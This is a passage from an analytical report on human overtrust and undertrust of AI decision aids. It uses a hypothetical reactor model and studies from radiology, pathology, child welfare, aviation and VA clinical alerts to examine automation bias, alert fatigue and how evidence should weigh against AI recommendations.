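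When the AI gives no warning, the reactor is overheating in only 5 of 97,907 episodes, so the odds of overheating are about 1 to 19,580. To raise them to 1 to 100, the operator needs other evidence that is about 196 times as likely to appear if the reactor is overheating as if it is normal. A slightly high gauge reading would not be enough. Much weaker evidence would justify overruling a warning and letting the feed run, since it would need to be only about 4.8 times as likely at a normal temperature as during overheating.

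These figures are based on the assumption that the operator's evidence is independent of the model's. If the model has already used the gauge reading that worries the operator, the absence of a warning partly reflects that reading, so the operator cannot give it full weight as new evidence. A smell, a noise or a call from a colleague beside the reactor may add more evidence than another look at the same screen.

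### An unsafe action without misplaced trust

Under the invented figures, an operator who makes the best decision after every warning stops the feed needlessly 1,998 times. Each of those stops is UCA-3, an unsafe control action, but none shows overtrust. An analyst therefore needs to judge whether an action was unsafe from the state of the plant, and whether the operator trusted the AI too much or too little from the evidence the operator had.

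| | Trust fitted the evidence | Trust was excessive or deficient |
|---|---|---|
| **Action was unsafe** | The operator stops the feed on a false warning that nothing contradicts | The operator lets the feed run because the model is silent, despite strong independent signs of overheating |
| **Action was safe** | The operator stops the feed on a correct warning | The operator dismisses a warning without looking, and it happens to be false |

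The remedy for the top left cell is to change the system, for example by reducing the model's false alarms or making the shutdown gentler. Teaching these operators to be more sceptical would probably make things worse, because they would also ignore some of the 95 correct warnings. The bottom right cell is easy to overlook because there is no accident to investigate. The operator who dismissed a false warning without looking was lucky, and may dismiss a correct one the same way.

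The table applies only where trust influenced the action, not where an operator believed a warning but ran out of time.

### An operator who accepts everything

An operator's acceptance rate and a model's accuracy are not enough to establish overtrust, even if the operator accepts every recommendation and the model is right 99% of the time.

The 99% is ambiguous because it doesn't separate missed overheating from false alarms. At this reactor, a device that never warned would be right in 99.9% of episodes but would catch no overheating. Two models could each make 1,000 mistakes in 100,000 episodes and lead to very different losses. If the first catches all 100 cases of overheating and gives 1,000 false alarms, an operator who accepts everything loses 1,000 units. If the second misses all 100 cases and gives 900 false alarms, the same operator loses 10,900 units, which is worse than ignoring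 the model. Accepting everything from the second model would be overtrust if the operator had seen its record.

The 100% acceptance rate does not prove overtrust either. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that anyone who accepts less than 98% of the recommendations from a model that is right 99% of the time must be right less often than the model alone. The calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious, which they are not for the reactor, but it shows that a very accurate model leaves few recommendations worth overriding.

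Suppose the model is the one that catches every case of overheating. When it gives a false alarm, the operator stops the feed and commits UCA-3. This is also overtrust only if something could have revealed the mistake. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish random errors, which have no recognisable pattern, from systematic ones, which people may learn to spot. If the false alarms are random and the gauges do not help, the operator can do no better than accept every warning. But if they occur whenever a technician tests a certain valve, and the operator can see that a test is under way, obeying those warnings is overtrust.

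If an operator has no evidence against the model because they never look at anything else, it is fairer to judge the decision not to look, based on how much effort a check would have taken and what it could have shown. With the model that detects 95% of cases, if a needless stop costs $100,000, a perfect check would be worth about $510 on average during a silent episode and, if there were time for it, about $95,000 after a warning. A glance at the gauges during silence is well worth the effort, but an hour's investigation probably is not.

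### When nobody knows the reliability

All of this depends on knowing how reliable the model is in the situation at hand, and often nobody does. The Dutch city that used Avola did not track its error rate. Even a plant that kept careful records would need a long time to measure the model's reliability on rare events. To show with 95% confidence that the model misses less than 5% of overheating cases, the plant would need 59 such cases in a row without a miss, according to a standard bound that Peh and colleagues use for another purpose. If overheating occurs in 1 of every 1,000 episodes, that would take about 59,000 episodes.

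An AI model's test results may not carry over to the plant, particularly if its developers trained it on an unrealistic share of emergencies. In von Felten and colleagues' experiment, 46 people used an AI tool to tell colds, influenza and dengue apart. Participants were less able to adjust their reliance to the tool's performance when it had learned from data with too many dengue cases. One objection is that if a tool's reliability is unknown, so is the right amount of trust, and "overtrust" is only a label that investigators apply after an accident.

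The objection holds against any standard that requires knowing the model's true reliability. It is weaker against a standard based on the evidence available at the time, because a decision often needs only a rough bound on reliability. With the other invented figures unchanged, the operator should obey a warning as long as the model catches at least 20% of overheating cases. A plant could be fairly confident that the model meets this threshold long before it could confirm a rate of 95%. The false-alarm rate is easier to estimate because normal episodes are plentiful.

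Not knowing how accurate the model is does more damage when the model gives no warning. Suppose the operator notices something 50 times as likely if the reactor is overheating as if it is normal. If the model catches 95% of overheating cases, the lack of a warning outweighs this evidence and the operator should let the feed run. If it catches fewer than about 80%, the operator should stop the feed. An operator who doesn't know which is true cannot tell whether relying on the lack of a warning is reasonable, and an investigator with no better information cannot fairly call it overtrust. If the reactor then overheats, the operator has still committed UCA-1, but it is more useful to ask why the plant gave operators a model without any way to interpret the lack of a warning.

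## Overtrust: following a recommendation that is wrong

If the reactor's operator commits UCA-3 by stopping the feed in response to a false warning, too much trust in the model is only one possible reason.

### Five explanations for one needless stop

| Explanation | What the operator did | What could have prevented the stop |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Let the warning settle the matter, although the gauges read normal and there was time to look | Checking the gauges |
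| Complacency | Had stopped watching the reactor during quiet running, so had nothing to compare the warning with | Regular monitoring beforehand |
| Anchoring | Read an ambiguous gauge as high after seeing the model's temperature estimate | Reading the gauge first |
| Obedience | Knew the warning was false but followed a rule that required a stop | A different rule |
| Reasonable reliance | Checked what there was to check, found nothing against the warning and stopped | A better model or better instruments |

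Automation bias and complacency both involve misplaced trust, unlike obedience and reasonable reliance, and they are hard to tell apart. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review in which Parasuraman and Manzey traced both to how people divide their attention. In practice, automation bias affects a decision, when a recommendation takes the place of a check, while complacency develops between decisions. Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Automation complacency*, describe complacency as wrongly assuming that a system is running smoothly and so not watching for trouble. They call it partly "learned carelessness", and doubt that experts are better protected from it than amateurs. An operator can be complacent for months without committing an unsafe control action, because skipping a check does no harm while the model is right.

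Anchoring is the pull of a value that a person has already seen. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, describe it with a weighted average:

final judgement = (1 − *w*) × own estimate + *w* × advice

The weight *w* is 0 if the person ignores the advice and 1 if they adopt it completely. Suppose a pathologist estimates that 20% of the cells in a sample are tumour cells, and the software shows 40%. If *w* is one half, the final estimate is 30%. Rosbach and colleagues cite research suggesting that a weight of about one half is generally rational when the advice is well intentioned and independent of the person's own estimate, so the pathologist is not necessarily overtrusting the software.

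### False warnings and misleading silence

In the late 1990s, Skitka, Mosier and their colleagues studied omission and commission errors in the same simulated flight task. Some participants had an automated aid that monitored the instruments, and others had only the instruments. When the aid failed to announce an event, participants who had it were more likely to miss the event than those without one. When the aid gave a wrong directive, many followed it even though accurate gauges contradicted it.

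In a commission error, the person receives an answer before they have finished looking for one. They may then stop looking, or keep looking but interpret what they find in light of the recommendation. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* suggests that interpretation matters as well as looking. Nine readers rated 20 brain scans with and without an AI tool that marked suspected aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels. On scans where the tool marked harmless variations in anatomy, inexperienced readers chose "unremarkable" in 63.3% of readings without the tool but only 23.3% with it. For very experienced readers, the figure was 63.3% both times. The tool marked the same vessels for everyone, so the inexperienced readers probably misinterpreted what they saw. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings.

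An omission error begins when the model gives no warning, so the operator has to decide to look without being prompted. The operator may look less, or may look just as carefully but dismiss a faint sign because the model did not flag it.

AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports an eye-tracking study in which ten readers interpreted mammograms unaided and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. The tool missed a cancer in 14 of the 60 test cases. In those cases, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the tool. Their eyes also settled on the images slightly less often (from 0.47 to 0.44 times a second) and for slightly less time (from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds). Such small changes seem unlikely to explain the loss of nearly half the detections, so the readers probably also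 discounted things they had seen.

When the tool marked healthy tissue, the same readers did better with it than without it, correctly clearing 39% of those cases rather than 21%. The tool showed a suspicion score with each mark, and low scores may have reassured readers. On one healthy mammogram, the scores were only 10% and 35%.

Withholding advice when a model's prediction is uncertain can cause omission errors. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) compared clinicians who saw all of an AI model's predictions with clinicians who did not see the uncertain ones. Withholding those predictions reduced the harm from automation bias overall, but clinicians missed more conditions that were present (false negatives). They may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong.

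A plant therefore cannot assume that operators who see through false warnings (UCA-3) will also notice overheating when the model is silent (UCA-1).

### Experiments with wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assign each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious an image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

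| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review, warns against applying these figures directly to practice, partly because the researchers simulated the AI system. The radiologists also had a suggestion for every mammogram, so the gap between the columns combines the benefit of right suggestions with the harm of wrong ones, and does not show how the radiologists would have rated the same images without suggestions.

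The measured rate of overtrust can depend heavily on whether a study includes a comparison without advice. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, had 13 family physicians hold 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In some consultations, the physicians could see suggestions from an assistant based on a language model. When its main suggestion was wrong, physicians who could see it gave a matching diagnosis 55.8% of the time. Physicians who could not see it still did so 38.8% of the time, presumably because the same features of a case misled both them and the assistant. The 17-point difference was too small to rule out chance. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a breast-imaging study of residents, counts any match with a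 wrong suggestion as automation bias, a rule that would include the whole 55.8%.

People seem to do worse with wrong advice than with no advice. Rosbach and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which faulty decision support made an incorrect clinical judgement 26% more likely. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals who were significantly less accurate when the AI was wrong than when they worked without it.

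Training in the use of AI does not eliminate overtrust. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the group with error-free advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the errors affected only the three altered cases, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the participants chose to consult ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice may have been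 larger.

A 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, also lacked a group without advice. It gave all 72 physicians faulty ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations because its purpose was to test a remedy rather than measure the harm.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians each answer 16 dermatology questions. After answering, the physicians saw a language model's answer with the sources it cited, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 48 cases, the physician's first answer was right and the model's was wrong. Physicians abandoned their correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought at least one source supported the model's answer, and in 2 of the 25 where they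 saw no support.

Many of those 15 changes of mind may have been reasonable, even though they look like overtrust. In 144 cases, the physician saw support for the model's answer and either the physician or the model, but not both, was right at first. The model was right in 121 of these cases (84%), so a physician who knew only that the sources seemed supportive would have done best to switch every time. Switching to a wrong answer was overtrust only if the physician should have caught the mistake from their own knowledge or a closer reading of the source. The physicians also decided for themselves which sources were supportive, and those already persuaded by the answer may have been more likely to see support.

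Rosbach and colleagues used a working AI tool whose errors were genuine. Twenty-eight pathology specialists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with the tool. The researchers used a threshold of 25%, which a form of DNA sequencing requires. They counted a case as automation bias if the specialist's first estimate was on the correct side of the threshold, but the tool's estimate and the specialist's second estimate were both on the wrong side. This happened in 38 of 560 assisted estimates, or about 7%.

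The 7% is hard to compare with the other results. It is a share of all estimates, including those where the tool was right and could not have caused this error, so the rate among wrong recommendations must be higher. But some specialists might have crossed the threshold on a second attempt without advice, because such estimates vary.

The count also separates automation bias from anchoring less cleanly than the definitions do. If the true figure were below 25%, the pathologist who moved from 20% to 30% would count as a case of automation bias despite weighting their own estimate and the tool's equally. Rosbach and colleagues measured anchoring separately and found that the specialists gave the tool's estimate an average weight of 0.44 and their own 0.55. These averages could describe specialists who usually compromised, or specialists who sometimes adopted the tool's figure outright and sometimes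 ignored it.

### What makes overtrust more likely

Inexperience has the most consistent support as a predictor of overtrust. Inexperienced readers were the most susceptible in both the mammography and the aneurysm experiments, and Rosbach and colleagues found that reliance on the tool fell as years of practice increased. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI output more often. The groups in these experiments were small, and experience gave only partial protection: wrong suggestions still cut the accuracy of the most experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study nearly in half. Experience probably helps people reject a wrong answer more than it helps them keep monitoring a system that seldom fails, which would fit Janhonen and colleagues' doubts about experts.

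The evidence on time pressure is mixed. Rosbach and colleagues gave the specialists a ten-second countdown for half of the images. With the countdown, the average weight the specialists gave the tool rose from 0.48 to 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1. Automation bias was equally common with and without the countdown, at 19 cases in 280. The errors in those cases were larger under time pressure, averaging 27.8 percentage points instead of 19.4, but the researchers did not test whether the difference was due to chance because there were so few cases. They also cite one earlier study in which time pressure increased reliance on automation and another in which it decreased reliance. A countdown also only partly reproduces the pressure of a long queue of cases.

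High workload plausibly increases overtrust, but the evidence is less direct. People doing several tasks at once have less attention for checking recommendations, and Rosbach and colleagues note that most research links automation bias to such settings. But the bias also appears when people have only one task, which suggests that the difficulty of checking may matter too. None of the experiments described here varied workload on its own.

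There is fairly firm evidence that the effort needed to correct a mistake has a small effect. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised experiment in which 2,784 online workers checked ten greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. The researchers chose the figures but told the workers that an AI system had supplied them. Some workers only had to mark each figure as right or wrong, while others also had to enter the correct value for any figure they marked wrong.

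Workers who had to enter a correction rejected fewer figures, both wrong and right. Their accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared in an analysis that controlled for other factors. The extra effort therefore changed the kind of mistakes people made more than the number. At the reactor, where a miss is far worse than a needless stop, that change could still matter a great deal.

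Whether workers caught a mistake depended much more on how hard it was to recognise than on how much effort it took to correct. They caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong part of a table, but only 31% of errors that they needed to understand the reporting rules to recognise. The low rate may reflect ignorance of the rules as much as trust in the AI, since people who did not understand the rules could have made the same mistakes without it.

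In the same experiment, workers' attitudes to AI strongly predicted their accuracy. Beck and colleagues had surveyed 1,230 of the workers about AI and automation a week beforehand. Those with less favourable views were more accurate and accepted fewer wrong figures, although they also rejected more right ones. The pattern held after the researchers allowed for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. This is a correlation, and the task favoured sceptics because four of the seven figures that counted towards the results were wrong. With a model that is nearly always right, the same scepticism could do more harm than good.

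Rare errors plausibly encourage overtrust, because people who seldom see a model fail have little reason to keep checking it. The experiments described here do not test this properly. Beck and colleagues made the first three figures either all right or all wrong, which tests first impressions rather than rarity, and found no meaningful effect on how workers treated the rest. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which the model was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 cases (2.3%). Pathologists adopted a wrong prediction, with harmful results, in 12 cases, which is 0.2% of all cases but one in ten of the model's errors. To find out whether rarity raises the risk from each error, researchers would need to vary the error rate within the same task.

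The evidence that fluent language causes overtrust is the weakest. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* asserts that fluent explanations make a language model's output more credible, but *Augmentation or erosion?* calls the concern plausible and found no study that tested it directly. The way a model presents its answer may matter more than how fluent the text is. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 radiologists to work alone or with GPT-4's advice in one of three formats. When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, 25% to 31% of answers matched it if the model gave little or no explanation, and 30% if it explained its reasoning step by step. When the model listed five possible diagnoses with short justifications, 63% to 80% of answers matched the wrong diagnosis at the top of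 the list.

The lists and the step-by-step explanations averaged about 209 and 189 words, so the amount of fluent text cannot explain the difference. However, the model's mistakes varied between formats, so some of the difference may come from the cases. Explanations also do not reliably protect people from a model's errors. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes a study in which clinicians' accuracy fell to 61.7% when they saw a biased model's predictions and to 63.9% when they also saw explanations, a difference that was not statistically significant.

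### When people override a faulty score

Some of the evidence for automation bias may reflect who takes part in experiments. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task or knowledge of it, while the other four studies, which found no bias, all used experts on tasks that suited their work. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the radiologists and physicians in the experiments above were also experts, although no patient depended on their answers.

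A study of real decisions at a child-welfare hotline is more encouraging. Staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide whether to investigate calls about possible abuse or neglect. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that predicts a child's risk from past records and shows it as a score from 1 to 20. A fault made some database queries return zeros, so the tool sometimes showed the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared the scores staff saw with the scores the tool should have shown, using data on 11,802 referrals from before and after the tool's introduction.

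Staff did use the tool. Before it was introduced, they investigated 58% of the cases it would have placed in the highest-risk group, and afterwards they investigated 71%. But they did not follow it blindly. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated nearly 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the rest. The extra investigations seem to have been worthwhile, because more than half of the underestimated cases they investigated later received services, compared with 15% of the others.

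Staff were less successful at correcting scores that were too high. The tool labelled the highest-risk cases as mandatory investigations, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to decline one. They investigated 66% of all cases with this label and 57% of those labelled by mistake. They overrode 43% of the mistaken labels despite the extra step, but this was only nine percentage points more than the 34% they overrode overall. Below the highest scores, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no such clear sign that staff corrected overestimates.

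The 57% does not measure overtrust. A score counts as "wrong" here if it differs from what the tool would have calculated with the right data, but a child with a lower score may still have needed an investigation. Some staff may also have disagreed with a label but chosen not to seek approval, which would be closer to obedience than to overtrust.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think access to other information was a key reason for the overrides. Staff heard what the caller said and could open the county's records, which still held the correct history when the tool had read it as zero. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The researchers could not separate these influences or determine whether staff who had only ever worked with the score would do as well.

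The tool did not explain its scores or show the data behind them. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that showing the data might have helped staff discover the fault, but might also have discouraged them from opening the original records.

In STPA's terms, the staff had feedback about the family that did not pass through the tool, and the fault did not affect that feedback. The reactor's operator would have the same protection against a fault in the model's data feed if the gauges had their own connection to the sensors. The gauges would not help if a sensor that supplied both the gauges and the model failed.

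## Undertrust: ignoring a recommendation that is right

In UCA-2, the reactor is overheating, the model recommends stopping the feed, and the operator lets the feed continue. Undertrust may be the cause, but operators also fail to act on correct warnings for reasons that have little to do with trust.

### Why an operator might ignore a correct warning

Suppose the operator phones a colleague beside the reactor, who reads a separate thermometer and reports a normal temperature, but the thermometer is faulty. Letting the feed run is unsafe, but the operator has good reason to reject the warning. Under the invented figures used earlier, evidence that is about five times as likely at a normal temperature as during overheating is enough to overrule a warning, and a reading from a separate thermometer would usually be much stronger evidence than that. The same decision would be undertrust if the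 operator dismissed the warning on weak evidence, such as a gauge that lags behind the temperature.

Alert fatigue is a loss of attention that builds up when people receive many alerts that need no action. A fatigued operator silences the alarm out of habit and may never consider whether this warning is right. The same operator might still think the model is quite reliable.

Algorithm aversion is a tendency to judge machines more harshly than people for their mistakes. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey let some participants see a statistical model's forecasts and its errors. Participants then chose whether to tie their pay to the model's forecasts or to a human's. Those who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it forecast better than the human. An operator who discounts the reactor's model after a false alarm is averse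 in this sense only if they would have discounted a colleague with the same record less heavily.

An operator may also believe a warning but be unable to act on it in time, because they are dealing with another emergency or waiting for a supervisor's signature. Trusting the model more would not help in these cases.

Several of these causes can be present at once. False alarms, for example, give people a reason to expect more of them and also wear down attention. A plant's event log might record only the model's warning and the lack of a response, so it would not show which cause was at work.

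### What false alarms do to the next response

Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005), in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, measured the effect of false alarms on 39 student pilots. Each pilot flew a simulated drone, searched for targets on the ground and watched gauges for system failures, which lasted 30 seconds. One group had no alerts, another had perfect alerts, and the other two had alerts that were 60% reliable. One of the unreliable systems gave three false alarms and missed one failure, while the other gave one false alarm and missed three failures. The alerts came from a simple simulated monitor, not a machine-learning model.

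When the pilots were busy inspecting a target, the results were:

| Alerts | Failures detected | Average response time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 11.5 seconds |
| Perfect | 100% | 4.8 seconds |
| Mostly false alarms | 42% | 23.3 seconds |
| Mostly misses | 58% | 14.8 seconds |

Busy pilots with frequent false alarms detected fewer than half as many failures as pilots with no alerts. They were also slower. Eye-tracking showed that pilots with frequent false alarms first looked at the gauges 16 seconds after an alert, compared with 4.5 seconds for pilots with perfect alerts. Wickens and colleagues estimate that the pilots with frequent false alarms then spent about 7.5 seconds longer checking that the alert was genuine. At the reactor, false alarms could therefore lead to UCA-4, a stop that comes too late, as well as UCA-2.

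When the pilots were less busy, every group detected every failure, and even the pilots who had frequent false alarms responded faster than those without alerts (3.0 seconds versus 7.2). So the harm came from false alarms combined with competing work. Each group had only about ten pilots, so the percentages are rough.

Wickens and colleagues separate compliance, which is responding when an alert sounds, from reliance, which they define narrowly as trusting that nothing is wrong when it is silent. In theory, false alarms should reduce only compliance. But the pilots with frequent false alarms looked at the gauges about twice as much as those with perfect alerts, although their system rarely missed a failure. They seem to have relied on the system less too, and so to have gained little of the attention that alerts are meant to free up.

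Designers can reduce false alarms by raising the warning threshold, but the system will then miss more real events, so the change is not always worthwhile. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, a system with four false alarms for every miss improved performance.

When the hazard is rare, a better model helps less than one might expect, because there are so many normal episodes in which it can give a false alarm. If engineers cut the reactor model's false-alarm rate from 2% of normal episodes to 0.2%, about two thirds of its warnings would still be false. An operator could then work with an excellent model for months and find that most of its warnings were false.

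### Alerts at the Department of Veterans Affairs

Clinicians at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) use an electronic health record with rule-based decision support software that alerts them to problems such as harmful drug interactions. Thomas and colleagues used STPA to look for weaknesses in this system, partly by interviewing people who work on it.

In their control structure, clinicians order tests and treatments for the patient. The software can show clinicians an alert or impose a "hard stop" that blocks an action. A health IT team writes, changes and removes the software's rules. Clinical councils, each made up of clinicians from one specialty, review requests for new rules and pass the useful ones to the IT team. The vendor, Oracle, supplies about a third of the rules ready-made.

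Three or four people manage the VA's roughly 4,000 rules, at least 1,000 each. This team mostly learns that a rule is broken when a clinician chooses to submit a ticket. Detailed logs disappear after 30 days, which makes older faults hard to diagnose. Data exist on how often clinicians override each rule, but reviewing them is outside the IT team's remit and nobody else has the job. Many groups wrongly assume that the IT team owns the rules and looks after their clinical content.

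The problem also occurs outside the VA. Thomas and colleagues cite a 2016 survey by Wright and colleagues in which 93% of chief medical information officers reported at least one malfunction of such software in the previous year. Of the respondents, 83% had learned of malfunctions from users' reports and only 21% from reviews of the software's performance.

Thomas and colleagues' scenarios for the clinicians include several reasons for ignoring a correct alert. In one, alert fatigue leads a clinician to give a treatment that interacts badly with the patient's condition. The software showed an alert, but the clinician sees so many that dismissing them has become a habit, and serious alerts look the same as trivial ones.

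In another scenario, a clinician does not order a test that good practice requires because they no longer believe what the software displays. Earlier rule changes had produced wrong alerts, and the software sometimes makes clinicians sign off an impossible task before they can reach the next screen. This is closer to undertrust, although the clinician had reasonable grounds for distrust. A third clinician sees two contradictory alerts, cannot tell which is current, and does what is familiar. It would be harsh to blame the result on this clinician's trust.

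The scenarios describe what could happen and give no frequencies, but they suggest a vicious circle. The VA depends on clinicians to report broken rules, and clinicians who dismiss alerts without reading them are unlikely to notice one. The rule then keeps producing the kind of bad alerts that led them to stop reading.

### From "overridden" to "nuisance"

In a 2026 presentation of the project, *The Deeper Causes Behind Alert Fatigue in Automated Systems*, Thomas, Kim and colleagues count 10 million alerts in 30 days and give two override rates, 85.1% and 92%. They define a nuisance alert as one that is false or needs no action to prevent harm, and put the software's nuisance rate at about 85–92% and its rate of true alerts at about 8–15%. The nuisance rates are the override rates, and the true-alert rates are what is left after subtracting them from 100%.

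The presentation contains reasons to doubt both override rates as measures of clinical judgement. A few rules account for the vast majority of the 85.1%, and several of them concern business processes rather than care. The 92% includes notices that only inform the clinician and have a single "OK" button. Clicking it counts as an override, even though the clinician has rejected nothing and had no other choice.

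The OK notices could have a small or large effect on the override rate. If they made up 50 of every 100 alerts, clinicians would have overridden 42 of the other 50, or 84%. If they made up 80, clinicians would have overridden 12 of the other 20, or 60%. Thomas and colleagues point out that nobody at the VA is responsible for calculating the rate for alerts that call for action.

An OK notice may well be a nuisance by the presentation's definition, since it requires no action. A high nuisance rate made up largely of such notices would be evidence of clutter, not of clinicians distrusting good advice.

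Treating every override as a nuisance assumes that clinicians were right each time, but the scenarios in the written analysis include clinicians who dismiss alerts they needed. If one in every thousand overrides was such a mistake, an override rate of 85.1% on 10 million alerts would imply about 8,500 ignored correct alerts in a month. Clinicians may also accept false alerts, which the presentation's method would count as true.

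The VA's clinicians probably see far too many needless alerts. If the true nuisance rate were below 30%, they would be wrongly dismissing more than half of all the alerts they receive. But the override rate alone cannot show how much they undertrust the alerts. To measure that, a reviewer would have to check a sample of overridden alerts against the patients' records.

### How many false alarms are too many

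Thomas and colleagues say that nuisance rates above about 10% can measurably degrade human performance, and that rates above roughly 10–30% are often worse than disabling all alerts. They cite a framework for managing medical alarms and a 2007 review by Wickens and Dixon, *The benefits of imperfect diagnostic automation*.

The review supports part of this. Wickens and Dixon estimate that an aid becomes worse than no aid below about 70% reliability, which is an error rate of about 30%. The upper figure of 30% probably comes from this estimate. The lower figure does not follow from it and may come from the alarm framework.

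However, reliability and nuisance rate measure different things. Reliability is the share of all cases the aid gets right, so misses lower it and correctly staying silent can raise it. The nuisance rate is the share of alerts that nobody needed. In the drone experiment, where failures were frequent, the error rate and the nuisance rate were fairly close. The system whose errors were mostly false alarms was wrong 40% of the time by the researchers' count, and between a quarter and a third of its alerts were false, depending on how one counts the ten events.

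When hazards are rare, a model can meet Wickens and Dixon's threshold for accuracy but exceed the presentation's thresholds for false warnings. The reactor's model is right in about 98% of episodes, far above Wickens and Dixon's threshold, yet more than 95% of its warnings are false, far above the presentation's. Switching it off would still be a mistake, because obeying every warning leads to far smaller losses than never stopping the feed. The presentation's thresholds are still useful as a caution about how people behave. An operator may stop obeying warnings that are nearly always false, even when obeying them would reduce losses, and the model's benefit would then disappear.

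According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, an aid must be about 75% reliable to be useful, but people may continue to depend on less reliable aids even though they would do better to ignore them.

### Experts who give good advice too little weight

Some of the resistance to alerts may be irritation at being interrupted, but people also underuse advice that arrives when they expect it. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, participants had to decide whether a signal was present, with an aid that gave its own judgement and how certain it was. The aid had a sensitivity (*d′*) of 3, so it would be right about 93% of the time if it favoured neither answer. People using it did little better than predicted by the least efficient ways of combining their judgement with the aid's, and they combined information much less efficiently than pairs of people working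 together. The researchers call this strong disuse.

Radiologists made a similar mistake in an experiment reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal and colleagues, 2023). Seeing an AI model's predictions did not improve their accuracy on average, but seeing contextual information about the patient did. The researchers attributed the missed benefit to two errors. Radiologists gave the predictions too little weight, and they treated the predictions as independent of their own reading, although both drew on the same image. The second error can make radiologists overconfident when they agree with the model, so advising them only to trust it more would be incomplete.

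In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, a study of bail decisions, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, apparently because they made better use of information it lacked. A ban on overrides would have prevented the majority's mistakes, but also the best judges' improvements. Judges may also have legitimate aims that the algorithm's measure of success leaves out, in which case some of the "worse" overrides were not errors of trust.

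Like the better judges, the child-welfare staff in Allegheny County had information that the tool did not. Radiologists looking at the same image as the model have less information that the model lacks, so they have less reason to reject its recommendation when its record is better than theirs.

### Is undertrust the more common error?

Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, observed both undertrust and overtrust in the same people. They ran two quiz tournaments in which 23 experienced players teamed up with 16 AI systems whose accuracy ranged from 30% to 80%. In one part of the game, each team agreed on its own answer, then saw suggestions from two AI teammates and gave a final answer. Teams failed to adopt a correct AI answer in 3.9% of opportunities and replaced their own correct answer with a wrong suggestion in 1.7%.

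The failure rate rose to 64.5% when one of the two AI teammates agreed with the team's wrong answer. Gor and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. The teams may instead have been sensibly siding with the majority, since one AI system supported their answer and only the other opposed it. When humans and AI disagreed, choosing whichever side the confidence scores favoured was hardly better than chance.

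Another part of the game showed the opposite pattern. An AI teammate could answer by itself, and the humans could mute it if they thought it was losing them points. They muted it too late in 73% of decisions, which is a form of overtrust, and too early in 18%. The early mistakes were larger, averaging 9.8 questions in a round of twenty. These figures compare the teams with a player who has perfect foresight, but real teams have to see a few wrong answers before they have any reason to mute.

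Earlier experiments also found both undertrust and overtrust. Schemmer and colleagues' participants rejected right advice far more often than they gave in to wrong advice, whereas Dratsch and colleagues' inexperienced radiologists were seldom right when the suggestion was wrong. One plausible reason is that Schemmer's participants and the quiz teams had committed to an answer before they saw the advice, while the radiologists saw the suggestion along with the image. Many of the VA's alerts also reach clinicians after they have decided what to order, which may make the alerts easier to dismiss.

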